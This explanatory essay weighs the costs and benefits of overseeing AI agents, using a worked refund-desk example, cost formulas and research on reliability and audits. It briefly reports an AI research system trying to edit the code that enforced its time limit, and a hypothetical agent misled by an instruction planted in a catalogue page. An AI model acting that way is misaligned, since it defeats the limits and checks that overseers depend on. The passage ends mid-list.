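# Trusting AI Agents with Consequential Work: Oversight, Its Costs and the Costs of Its Failure

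## What AI agents do at work, and what overseeing them means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, plans the steps towards it and carries them out using tools such as software, accounts and websites. Unlike a chatbot, which gives an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent can send emails, change records or move money itself.

An agent's developer is the company that trains the underlying model or builds the agent around it. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to work and is responsible for the result. Usage of "deployer" varies, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses it only for whoever operates the system and serves it to users, which can be the developer itself.

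The number of exchanges between a person and an agent shows how much of the work the agent takes over. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, looked at people who used Claude to produce blog posts and articles. The median conversation took 13 rounds in the chat app and its companion tool Cowork, while the median session in Claude Code, an agent that programmers use, had a single human prompt. With twelve fewer rounds, a person has twelve fewer chances to notice that the draft is going wrong.

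People often claim that AI agents need reliable oversight before they are brought into the economy. What this means depends on what the agents do, what can go wrong and who bears the damage.

### One refund, from instruction to payment

A hypothetical online shop sells household goods and receives 1,000 refund requests a week, averaging $80 each. Clerks used to settle them, but the shop now uses an AI agent. A customer writes in about a kettle that arrived cracked.

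1. A manager has given the agent its goal in plain language: settle refund requests under the returns policy, pay those that qualify, refuse the rest and give a reason. She has attached the policy and connected the inbox, the order database, the courier's tracking page, the payment system and outgoing email.
2. The model turns the goal and the customer's message into a plan: find the order, see whether it falls within the 30-day window, confirm delivery, look at the photo of the damage, make sure nobody has refunded the order already.
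3. The model cannot open a database. It writes a short structured request, ordinary software around the model runs it and hands back the result as text, and the model writes the next request in light of that result. (Engineers call the surrounding software scaffolding, and each request a tool call.) If the search turns up two orders from the same customer, the plan has to change.
4. The model writes a request that names the order, the card and the sum of $80. The payment system pays, as it would for a clerk.
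5. The agent marks the order as refunded and emails the customer.

That makes seven tool calls or so, and nobody at the shop has looked at any of them.

The manager has delegated some decisions as well as the typing. Her policy covers goods "damaged in transit" but has no rule for hairline cracks or blurred photos, so the agent decides those cases. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes this as delegating discretion along with action. It locates failures in what it calls the goal-plan-execution gap. The model may misread the goal, so that the agent refuses every customer whose photo is blurred. Or the plan may be sound but carried out badly, as when the payment system times out, the agent sends the request again, and the customer receives $160.

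### What makes work consequential

Work is consequential when an error in it costs money, harms someone or is hard to undo. An $80 mistake is small, but an agent that can pay any amount can make a much larger one. Reversibility matters as much as the size of the loss. The shop can cancel a payment that is still in a queue, but once the money has reached the customer's card, the shop has to ask the customer to return it.

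An agent's mistakes can also harm third parties. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses loses $80, and had no say in whether the shop should use an agent.

The delay before an error is discovered is easier to overlook. The customer who was wrongly refused will probably complain within days, but the one who received $160 has little reason to write in, and the shop may not find out until it closes the quarter's books, if at all. A shop that judges its agent by complaints will therefore miss almost all overpayments. Chan and colleagues give a slower case, an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff over a long period. Bias in its choices could become entrenched in the company before anyone noticed, and might be visible only across many companies.

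Most of what agents do is harmless by these standards. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But this figure counts single calls, and an agent could have a very low share of irreversible calls and still make one in every case it handles. In the kettle case, most of the seven calls look things up or update a record, but two, the payment and the email, cannot be taken back.

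### What oversight consists of

Oversight is everything that lets people or software detect an agent's errors and stop or correct them. Verification is one part of oversight, checking whether a particular piece of work, such as the kettle refund, is right.

Passi and Singh sort oversight by when it happens. Steering happens before the work starts, as when the shop caps refunds at $200 each in the payment system. Monitoring happens during the work. For example, a clerk must approve any refund above $100 before the money goes out. Auditing happens afterwards. Every Friday a supervisor rechecks fifty settled cases, which is too late to prevent errors in those cases but helps the shop estimate how often the agent errs.

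According to Passi and Singh, a person in this process provides oversight only if four conditions hold: the person must know what the system can and cannot do, see enough of what it did, have real control over it, and be able to step in while that still helps. Suppose the clerk's screen reads "Refund $120?" with two buttons. The clerk can stop the refund in time but cannot tell that it should be stopped, because the screen leaves out that the customer had two orders and that the agent picked the wrong one.

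The same paper argues that agents will always need human oversight because failure is an ordinary part of how they work. It concedes that an agent loses much of its practical value if people have to review every action. It also argues that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than a poor one, because people become complacent when failures are rare. The fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory, so these arguments still need to be tested for a refund desk, where no measurements yet support them.

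### The delegation problem

Economists knew about this difficulty long before anyone could delegate work to software. The person who delegates, whom they call the principal, sees less than the person who acts, whom they call the agent. The shop's owner cannot tell whether a clerk read the policy before approving the claim, and finding out takes up the time the owner hired the clerk to save. The usual remedies are to check the work, reward good results and limit what the agent may do. Chan and colleagues point to supervision and performance reviews for employees, and to audits, company reports and directors' legal duties for a firm's managers.

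Rewards carry over worst to AI agents. A refund agent draws no wage and owns nothing that a court could take. The shop can switch it off to end the losses, but being able to do so doesn't ensure that the agent behaves better beforehand. The developer does use something like a reward during training, when it scores some outputs above others. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares this scoring to an incomplete contract, because a developer cannot score every situation, just as an employer cannot write down what to do in every situation. If training had rewarded customer satisfaction, an agent would score rather well by paying every claim. Hadfield and Koh conclude that although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". The deployer had no part in the training and so knows even less.

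Checking works for agents as it does for people, and in some ways works better. Software can log every tool call in order, which is closer monitoring than any clerk would accept. The shop can also test the agent on a thousand of last year's cases before letting it make payments. But agents' errors are less independent than people's. If one clerk in ten misreads the policy, a tenth of the cases suffer, whereas an agent that misreads it may do so in every case of that kind. Chan and colleagues raise the same concern about separate firms whose agents run on the same model and share its weaknesses.

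Limits probably carry over best. A payment system that rejects anything above $200 does so whatever the agent planned, while a rule in a staff handbook works only if staff follow it. But the agent must not be able to alter the limit. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test by the company Sakana AI of its AI Scientist, a system for automating research. When experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code that set the limit.

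### How far firms use agents, and for what

Official statistics give the most cautious picture, though they do not count agents separately. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI of any kind from December 2025 to early May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses the same survey, with about 117,000 responses to its AI supplement and a response rate of around 10%. Among firms that used AI, 66% used it solely to help with tasks that workers still did. Sales and marketing was the most common area, at 52%. The abstract of the paper's working version reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Comparisons with earlier years need care because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025, from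 AI in "producing goods or services" to AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Most figures on agents themselves come from companies with something to sell. The consultancy McKinsey, which advises firms on AI, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 and defined agents much as above, as systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said theirs was scaling agents, meaning it had moved beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The numbers are much lower within any one function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing.

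Other vendors' surveys run higher. In one by Genpact, which sells AI and outsourcing services, 79% of respondents had agents in production, but only 20% said their firms used them broadly and consistently, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026). IBM, which sells AI systems, surveyed 1,667 senior executives responsible for AI, and 48% said agents act across workflows, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). These results conflict less with the census than they seem to, because the Census Bureau samples employers of every size, including very small ones, while IBM surveyed executives already responsible for AI. Together, the results suggest that many large firms now run agents somewhere, few run them everywhere, and most small firms have none.

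Nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled were for software engineering. Customer service, finance, sales and e-commerce each made up a few per cent at most. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic sells Claude, the model the agents used, and had Claude classify the calls. Anthropic could not see reviews that customers carried out later, and could not always tell real actions from simulated ones. The data end in early 2026, which makes them old for a field that changes so quickly.

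### Three readings of "precondition"

The claim that agents need reliable oversight before they can enter the economy combines three statements, any one of which could be true while the other two are false.

- **Adoption:** without reliable oversight, firms will not give agents consequential work at all.
- **Profit:** firms may give agents such work anyway, but without reliable oversight the deployer loses by it.
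- **Social benefit:** the deployer may even gain, but without reliable oversight the losses to everyone else outweigh that gain.

The adoption reading is a prediction about behaviour, and the usage data offer evidence both for and against it. Most agents in Anthropic's sample had some safeguard, as one would expect if firms insisted on them. But about a fifth of the calls showed none, and human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, where a mistake is presumably harder to spot. In IBM's survey, 75% of executives reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. Firms may be holding back until they can oversee the agent properly, or their approval procedures may just be slow.

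Whether delegation pays the deployer depends on error rates, losses and checking costs, so oversight is an expense as well as a protection. At Anthropic, it can take much of employees' time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the company's research that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. Anthropic is an extreme case and has a stake in the findings. Gains are harder to find elsewhere. Among Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents, 37% credited AI with any contribution to operating profit, about the same as a year before,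 although the use of agents at large firms had risen by half.

The social reading includes people who do not appear in the deployer's accounts. Suppose the refund agent wrongly turns down one honest customer in fifty, and half of those give up without complaining. The shop keeps their $80 and saves the clerks' wages, so the agent looks like a success in its accounts, and better oversight would lower the profit. Working out whether such losses stay small or add up across an economy full of agents takes economic modelling, which the shop's manager has no reason to do.

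## Working out whether delegation pays, with and without checking

The manager of the refund desk has three ways to settle a claim. A clerk can do it, the agent can do it alone, or the agent can do it and somebody checks the result before the money leaves. In each case the shop pays for the work and for the errors that get through. To compare them, the manager needs four quantities:

- **p**, the error rate: the share of cases the agent gets wrong
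- **L**, the loss: what one uncaught error costs, on average
- **d**, the catch rate: the share of errors that a check stops
- **k**, the checking cost: what it costs to check one case, including delay

If the agent costs c per case to run, and a clerk costs w and has an error rate of q, the expected cost per case is:

- Clerk: w + qL
- Agent, unchecked: c + pL
- Agent, checked: c + k + (1 − d)pL

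In the last line, the check stops a share d of the errors, so the shop pays for the remaining 1 − d.

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. A clerk costs $6 per refund and gets 1% wrong, while the agent costs $0.30 and gets 2% wrong. An error costs $150, which is more than the average refund of $80 because someone has to sort out the mistake and some customers never come back. A check costs $2.

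The clerk then costs $6 + $1.50 = $7.50 per refund. The unchecked agent costs $0.30 + $3 = $3.30, less than half as much, even though it errs twice as often. Adding a check that catches 80% of errors lowers the agent's cost to $2.90. If the check catches only 13.6%, a rate that researchers have measured among human reviewers, the cost rises to about $4.89.

### When a check is worth its price

The unchecked agent costs dpL − k more than the checked agent, so a check pays only when the losses it prevents (dpL) exceed its price (k). On the refund desk, pL is $3, so a $2 check has to catch at least 67% of errors to break even.

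This rule depends on the agent's error rate but not on the clerk's wage or the agent's running cost. If the error rate fell to 1%, even a perfect check would save only $1.50 per refund and would no longer be worth its $2 cost.

The loss from a missed error matters just as much. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026) gives a measured break-even for an AI reviewer that looked at code changes before the automated tests ran. The review added 5.6 seconds for a sound change and saved 8.8 seconds for a faulty one, so it saved time overall only if more than 39% of changes were faulty. The threshold is that high because the tests would have caught the fault anyway, so a miss by the reviewer wasted only a few seconds of computing.

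Someone also has to redo the cases that a check stops. If a clerk does this for $6, it adds about 10 cents per refund to the cost of the 80% check and raises the break-even catch rate to 69%. This addition is small because the agent is usually right. Redoing work mattered much more in *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's comparison of AI models with professionals on real work tasks, which adds up the model's time, an expert's review and a full redo whenever the output falls short. OpenAI had announced that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that the paper's own figure for GPT-5, a 2025 model, is 1.12 to 1.39 times once review and redoing are counted. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if the model never erred. Newer models need fewer redos, but they can't exceed 3.6 times unless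 review gets quicker.

A reviewer can also catch more errors by taking longer. In Lijo's model, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error, and each missed error wastes ten hours. To minimise the total time spent on review and lost to errors, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if the AI errs in 10% of drafts, and about 4 minutes if it errs in 2%. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A more accurate AI therefore shortens the review but doesn't reduce the share of drafts that go out with an error until its own error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking takes more time than it saves.

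### Adding a rare, large loss

Suppose each refund also carries a 1-in-10,000 chance that the agent causes a $100,000 loss. For example, it might get stuck in a loop over a weekend and repeat the same refunds, making 1,250 wrong payments of $80. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar hypothetical, in which a purchasing agent reads a vendor's catalogue page containing an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent overpays by 20% on forty orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order.

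The rare loss adds $10 to the expected cost of every refund, more than three times what the ordinary errors cost.

| Who settles the refund | Ordinary errors only | With the rare loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Agent, unchecked | $3.30 | $13.30 |
| Agent, check catches 80% | $2.90 | $4.90 |
| Agent, check catches 13.6% | $4.89 | $13.53 |

The checked agent now costs $2.30 plus whatever part of the $13 in expected losses the check doesn't prevent. It is cheaper than the clerk only if the check prevents more than 60% of those losses.

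With ordinary errors alone, the shop gains from the agent whether the check is good, bad or absent, so oversight isn't a precondition for profit. With the rare loss included, it is, and the check has to be good. The shop that buys the 13.6% check pays slightly more than the shop with no check, and both would have done better to keep their clerks.

The table understates the cost of using the agent with checking, because it assumes that the check stops large losses as often as ordinary errors. A reviewer who looks at refunds one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of 1,250 duplicates. If the check caught 80% of ordinary errors and none of the large losses, the agent would cost $12.90. The table also assumes that a clerk cannot cause a $100,000 loss, which is roughly right for someone who pays refunds one at a time during working hours.

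### Checking only some cases

Some refunds are riskier than others, so the shop can save money by checking only the risky ones. If every refund carried the same risk, dpL would exceed k for all of them or for none, and the shop should check everything or nothing. Suppose 100 of the week's 1,000 refunds look doubtful, because the photo is blurred or the customer has two orders, and those 100 contain 15 of the 20 errors. Checking only those 100 costs 20 cents per refund, averaged over all 1,000. The 80% check then stops 12 errors, and the total cost is $1.70 per refund, against $2.90 for checking everything. Even the 13.6% check is now slightly cheaper than no checking, at $3.19 per refund.

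A single case is worth checking when its chance of error exceeds k/(dL), which is 1.7% for the better check and 9.8% for the worse one. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues more generally that a reviewer who rechecks reliable code has less time for fragile code.

The shop could instead hand doubtful cases to a clerk outright. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that an agent should do this when its probability of being right falls below 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. If labour costs $6 and an error costs $150, that threshold is 96%. The proof assumes the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) replaces the 1 with the reviewer's reliability, so for a clerk who is right 99% of the time the threshold drops to 95%.

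To apply either rule, a deployer must know how likely the agent is to be right, and the agent's own estimate is a poor guide. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Some tended to act when their accuracy was little better than chance, while others escalated when it was over 90%, and models from the same family differed widely. Instructions helped some models. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, and let it reason for longer, its share of cost-minimising choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. The models were mostly small and are now old, so the percentages have probably changed. A deployer would still have to measure its own agent's escalation threshold before relying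 on it.

#### Using past records to decide

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, base the decision on the firm's own records, which an organisation can examine before it has an agent at all. Their oversight-cost formula, in words, is:

cost per case = (cost of an agent's step × number of steps) + (extra cost of a human step × steps sent to a person) + (penalty × errors in the steps left to the agent)

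A step goes to a person if the situation is rare in the records, the money involved is large, or staff in that situation have done many different things next. Entropy, in bits, measures how varied those next steps were. An even split between two next steps is 1 bit, and an even split among four is 2 bits.

They applied this to 251,734 purchasing cases from a multinational company, each running from order to invoice payment. With the limit at 2 bits, the agent could take 72.2% of steps, but only 49.6% of cases could be completed without a person. At 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%. So even when an agent can handle half the steps, staff may still have to work on nearly every case.

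They then simulated an agent on later cases from the same company. Loosening the limit from 1.5 to 2.25 bits cut human interventions from 3.02 to 1.90 per case, but the share of cases completed safely fell from 55.6% to 45.2%. At the refund desk's price of $2 per intervention, the looser limit saves $2.24 per case, while roughly one more case in ten is not completed safely. It saves money overall only if each of those additional failures costs less than about $22.

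Those completion rates measure how predictable the work was, and they are a poor guide to what a current AI agent could do. The simulated agent picked the most common next step, and Pal and Bhattacharya counted it as wrong whenever the staff had done something else, even if its choice would have been fine.

#### What a handover costs

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, ran with real customers in August 2024. An AI agent answered standard queries while monitoring software and human supervisors watched for trouble. A supervisor took over in 65% of the agent's 11,069 chats. The chats that the agent finished alone were 64.6% shorter than comparable chats with human staff. Those that a supervisor took over were longer than if a person had handled them throughout, by 9.5% when the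 supervisor stepped in unprompted, 19.1% when the software flagged a technical problem and 40.8% when it flagged an upset customer. Service quality matched that of human staff after takeovers for technical problems, but after takeovers for upset customers, ratings fell by 0.93 points on a five-point scale and more customers had to get in touch again.

Today's agents presumably need fewer handovers than an agent from 2024. But a late handover still wastes the time already spent, and k has to include that time.

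Checking only the doubtful cases also does little to prevent a disaster that could start in any case. If the $100,000 loss is equally likely on all 1,000 refunds, the shop that checks only its 100 doubtful cases pays $10.90 per refund, more than a clerk would cost. So the shop also has to check cases where the stakes are high, such as every batch of payments above a certain total.

### Random audits

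A shop that checks only doubtful cases never sees the ones in which the agent is confidently wrong. If the agent confidently misreads the gift-card policy, every gift-card refund will go through. The obvious remedy is to check a random sample, as the supervisor does by rechecking fifty cases each Friday. This costs $100 a week, or 10 cents per refund.

The chance that a sample of fifty cases includes an error depends on the error rate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of the work is faulty. At the refund agent's 2% error rate, the same confidence takes 228 audits, and the fifty cases audited each Friday will include an error in about 64% of weeks. Showing that an agent no longer needs checking also takes many audits. By Lijo's rule, the number of consecutive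 error-free audits needed is about three divided by the error rate below which checking costs more than it saves. For the 80% check that rate is 1.7%, so the shop needs roughly 180 error-free audits in a row.

Deterrence is another reason economists give for auditing at random. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered an investor and the owner of a small firm. Only the owner sees how the business did, and the owner must pay for an audit to prove it to the investor. If they must fix in advance which reports lead to an audit, the best contract is an ordinary loan with bankruptcy, in which the owner owes a set amount and is audited only after reporting being unable to pay it. The audits follow bad news because an owner could gain by inventing it.

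Townsend then showed that auditing a random sample of the bad reports can be better still. Suppose an owner gains $1,000 if a lie goes undetected and loses $5,000 if an audit exposes it. Auditing one bad report in five is enough to deter lying, since a lie then loses the owner $200 on average, and the owner pays for only a fifth as many audits as when every bad report is audited.

The refund desk can use this against customers who send pictures of other people's broken kettles, but not against the agent, which has nothing of its own to lose. Townsend's audits also always reveal the truth, while the shop's better check misses one error in five.

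Deterrence works only if customers can't predict which claims the shop will audit, so the agent should not choose them. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four models to send about 1% of customer requests to human review at random. GPT-6 Sol picked nine of 1,008 requests, close to the target, but it chose by ID number and took five of the six requests whose IDs fell in the lowest 1% of the range. Anyone who knew this and could influence the ID could avoid review. The other three models picked between zero and four. When the researchers supplied a random number with each request, all four models followed it almost always. The simplest solution is to have ordinary software select the requests at random.

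### When the checker bears little of the loss

The calculations so far treat the shop as a single decision-maker. In practice, a clerk does the checking, decides how carefully to do it and bears only a small part of the loss. Suppose a missed error causes the clerk trouble as bad as losing $20. A careful check then saves the clerk 32 cents per case in expected trouble but takes $2 worth of effort. A miss would have to cost the clerk $125 before careful checking was worth the effort.

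In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict. A worker chooses how much work to delegate to an AI and how thoroughly to check it. The worker's best choice is always to do everything by hand, delegate everything unchecked, or delegate everything and check it. Because the worker's gain is proportional to the share delegated, a slight change in skill or cost can make the worker switch abruptly from one of these options to another. A manager who expects standards to slip gradually may therefore get no warning.

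The institution usually loses more from an error than the worker does. Delegating without checking can therefore be in a worker's interest even when it leaves the institution worse off than before it had AI. Buying a better AI can make this worse, because workers who are bad at checking then find it worthwhile to delegate tasks they used to do properly by hand. Huang and colleagues find that paying workers for checking, where the institution can observe it, narrows the range of cases in which this happens.

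Huang and colleagues show how to fill in the model with one clinician's diagnoses of 38 cases. Alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases, and the AI did so in 36.8%. With the AI's help, the clinician matched them in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time. They infer from this that the clinician detected only 9.3% of the AI's errors. But the difference between 36.8% and 39.5% is a single case, so the example provides almost no evidence about clinicians in general.

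### Where the sum misleads

An average is a poor guide for a shop that a single loss could close. At 1,000 refunds a week, a 1-in-10,000 event happens about once every ten weeks. With the 80% check, it still happens about once a year, and the chance of at least one within the year is about 65%. The shop saves an average of $2.60 per refund compared with clerks, or about $135,000 a year, but if it has only $60,000 in the bank, it may close before it saves that much. The shop could insure against the loss, but it would then have to include the premium in the calculation.

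The formulas also leave out false blocks, where a check stops a good refund. Suppose the 80% check wrongly stops 5% of good refunds, and each costs $10 in staff time and annoyed customers. That adds 49 cents per refund, more than the 40 cents the check had been saving, so the shop is now better off without the check unless it also faces the rare loss. A reviewer can reach a very high catch rate by stopping nearly everything, so a catch rate means little without the rate of false blocks.

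These calculations depend on estimates, and underestimating the AI's error rate can waste more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's example with an AI that errs in 10% of drafts, a reviewer who believes the error rate is ten times lower than it is saves 12 minutes of checking per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. A reviewer who overestimates the rate tenfold loses about seven minutes. The other inputs are no more certain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* acknowledges that nobody has estimated the parameters of its own cost model, including the harm from an unreviewed action and how far one error spreads into others.

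Finally, the deployer takes L from its own accounts, which omit other people's losses. Suppose that 5 of the 20 weekly errors are wrongful refusals and the customers never complain. The shop keeps $80 on each of these instead of losing $150. Its average loss per error falls from $150 to $92.50, and the 80% check now saves it only $1.48 per refund, so the shop would drop the check if it cost $2 per refund.

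## Measuring how often the agent gets the work wrong

The refund desk calculations used an assumed error rate of 2% for the agent. A real manager has to find the error rate, and the easiest figures to find are benchmark scores, which developers publish when they release a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them.

One model can score very differently on two benchmarks. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The same model scores 93.4% on a test of elementary tasks, such as counting the mugs in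 a picture, from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026).

Neither score gives the error rate for refunds. A freelance project is usually a much bigger job than a refund, and matching a professional is a high standard. The elementary questions are a biased sample, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had got wrong. Both scores also count every failure equally, but a failure could cost the shop $80 or $100,000.

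Even the ranking of models changes with the test. In Anthropic's table, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores about 21% on the freelance projects, half of Fable 5.2's score, but it beats Fable 5.2 on the elementary questions, with 96.8%. Benchmarks can help a manager decide which agents to try, but they can't supply p.

### Right once and right every time

A score also depends on how many attempts the tester allows and whether one or all of them must succeed. If its errors are independent, an agent that is right 96% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight attempts, but it has only a 72% chance of succeeding in all eight (0.96 to the power 8). Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. Pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the good attempt, as automated tests often can for software. It doesn't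 suit the refund agent, which pays the customer on its first attempt.

Kelly and colleagues measured both. They wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four and put each question to 18 models six times. The questions in a family test the same skill but differ in names, wording or layout. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their chance of answering all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row, averaged 86%. Small differences between models on a single try became large on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 points on the first and 29.4 points on the second.

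GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on one try and 92.4% on 16 in a row. If its errors had been independent, the second score would have been only about 70%. It was higher because the model mostly failed the same questions every time. Running such an agent twice and comparing the answers would therefore reveal few of its errors. But once somebody has found them, they are easier to manage, since the shop can send that kind of case to a clerk. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

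Agents that use tools show the same range. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on interpreting satellite images, ran each agent three times on 226 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 and gave mixed results on 13. GPT-6 Luna was right all three times on 42 and gave mixed results on 100.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn this difference into a score. If an agent succeeds in a share s of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2s − 1)², and its overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task half the time scores 0, though both are 50% accurate. The paper has eleven other measures, including how much accuracy drops when tools time out, when a database returns its columns in a different order,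 or when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Across 15 models and two benchmarks, accuracy had improved much more than reliability over two years of releases.

Newer models may be improving. On Kelly and colleagues' 16-in-a-row measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and its successor, Fable 5.2, 73.7%. Images remain a weak point, which matters to a shop that judges cracks from photos. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning hardly helped. Longer reasoning raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbol-handling tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

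In the cost formulas, p is the error rate on a single try, because the agent handles each refund once. The stricter measure matters when one error spoils a whole batch. If the shop sent refunds to the bank in files of 50 and the bank rejected any file containing an error, a 2% error rate would leave 36% of files usable.

### Errors in long jobs

Errors accumulate within a job as well. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. The kettle refund took about seven tool calls, so an agent that gets 99% of calls right would get 7% of refunds wrong. To get only 2% wrong, it would need to get 99.7% of calls right.

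This arithmetic assumes that any error makes the whole task fail and that steps don't affect one another. Agents do better than the first assumption suggests because they can recover from some errors, for example by searching again when a search returns nothing. The second assumption may make them look more reliable than they are. In four experiments reported in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two openly available reasoning models a shorter and a longer version of the same problem. The longer version had twice as many steps, and accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared, was lower every time. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists of data in the prompt. An error rate per step measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for long ones.

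#### Two models of failure over time

Evaluators often describe agents by the length of job they can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times people on a set of tasks and estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. One of its researchers explains in a note on the method's limits (METR, 2026) that the estimates are imprecise and that the horizon measures how much human labour the agent can replace at a 50% success rate. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for eight hours.

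A 50% failure rate is far too high for a refund desk, so a deployer needs to know how the success rate changes with the length of the job. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest answer, a constant chance of failure for every minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. The chance of completing a job of length t then falls exponentially, as 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. Under this model, the agent reaches 80% success only on jobs up to about a third of h, and 99% only on jobs up to about a seventieth of h, which is about seven minutes for an agent with an eight-hour horizon.

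Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during the job. The chance of success becomes 2^(−(t/h)^κ). The failure rate is constant when κ (kappa) is 1 and falls as the job goes on when κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result and withdrew his earlier hypothesis.

The two models diverge widely away from the 50% point. These are the success rates they give an agent with an eight-hour horizon:

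| Time a person needs | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98.6% | 93.4% |
| 1 hour | 91.7% | 82.0% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 3.1% | 16.2% |

If a refund takes a clerk ten minutes, the unchecked agent costs $2.45 per refund under the constant rate and $10.15 under the falling rate, compared with $7.50 for the clerk. The manager therefore can't decide from a published horizon alone whether to use the agent, even if the horizon is exact.

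The models also imply different ways to supervise long jobs. If the failure rate is constant, a job that has gone well for six hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first, so checks should be spread evenly. If the rate falls, checks should come early. But Zhao proves that a horizon curve can't show whether the rate falls within a job. If tasks differ in difficulty but each has a constant failure rate, the hard ones fail first and the average curve flattens, even though no single job becomes safer as it goes on. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help separate the two explanations. Zhao describes an anonymous 2026 paper that tried this on METR's data and found that failure rates rise during a task. Hamilton's curve is therefore not a good reason to relax checks late in a long job.

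Another problem with published horizons for 80% success is that they roughly describe a task of average difficulty for its length. A deployer has to take whichever task arrives, and a few very hard ones lower the success rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates the resulting difference in the horizon at about a factor of ten.

### A trial on the deployer's own cases

The manager can measure p directly by running the agent on the shop's own refunds before it can pay anyone.

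1. She writes down what counts as an error before anyone sees a result. The list should include refusing a valid claim and paying the right sum to the wrong card, as well as paying a claim that the policy excludes.
2. She draws cases at random from a full year of the inbox, including the Christmas rush and the blurred photos. She can include extra cases of a rare kind if she corrects for it afterwards. If gift cards are 5% of refunds but half the sample, and the agent gets 10% of them wrong and 1% of the rest, its error rate is 1.45%. The uncorrected sample would suggest 5.5%.
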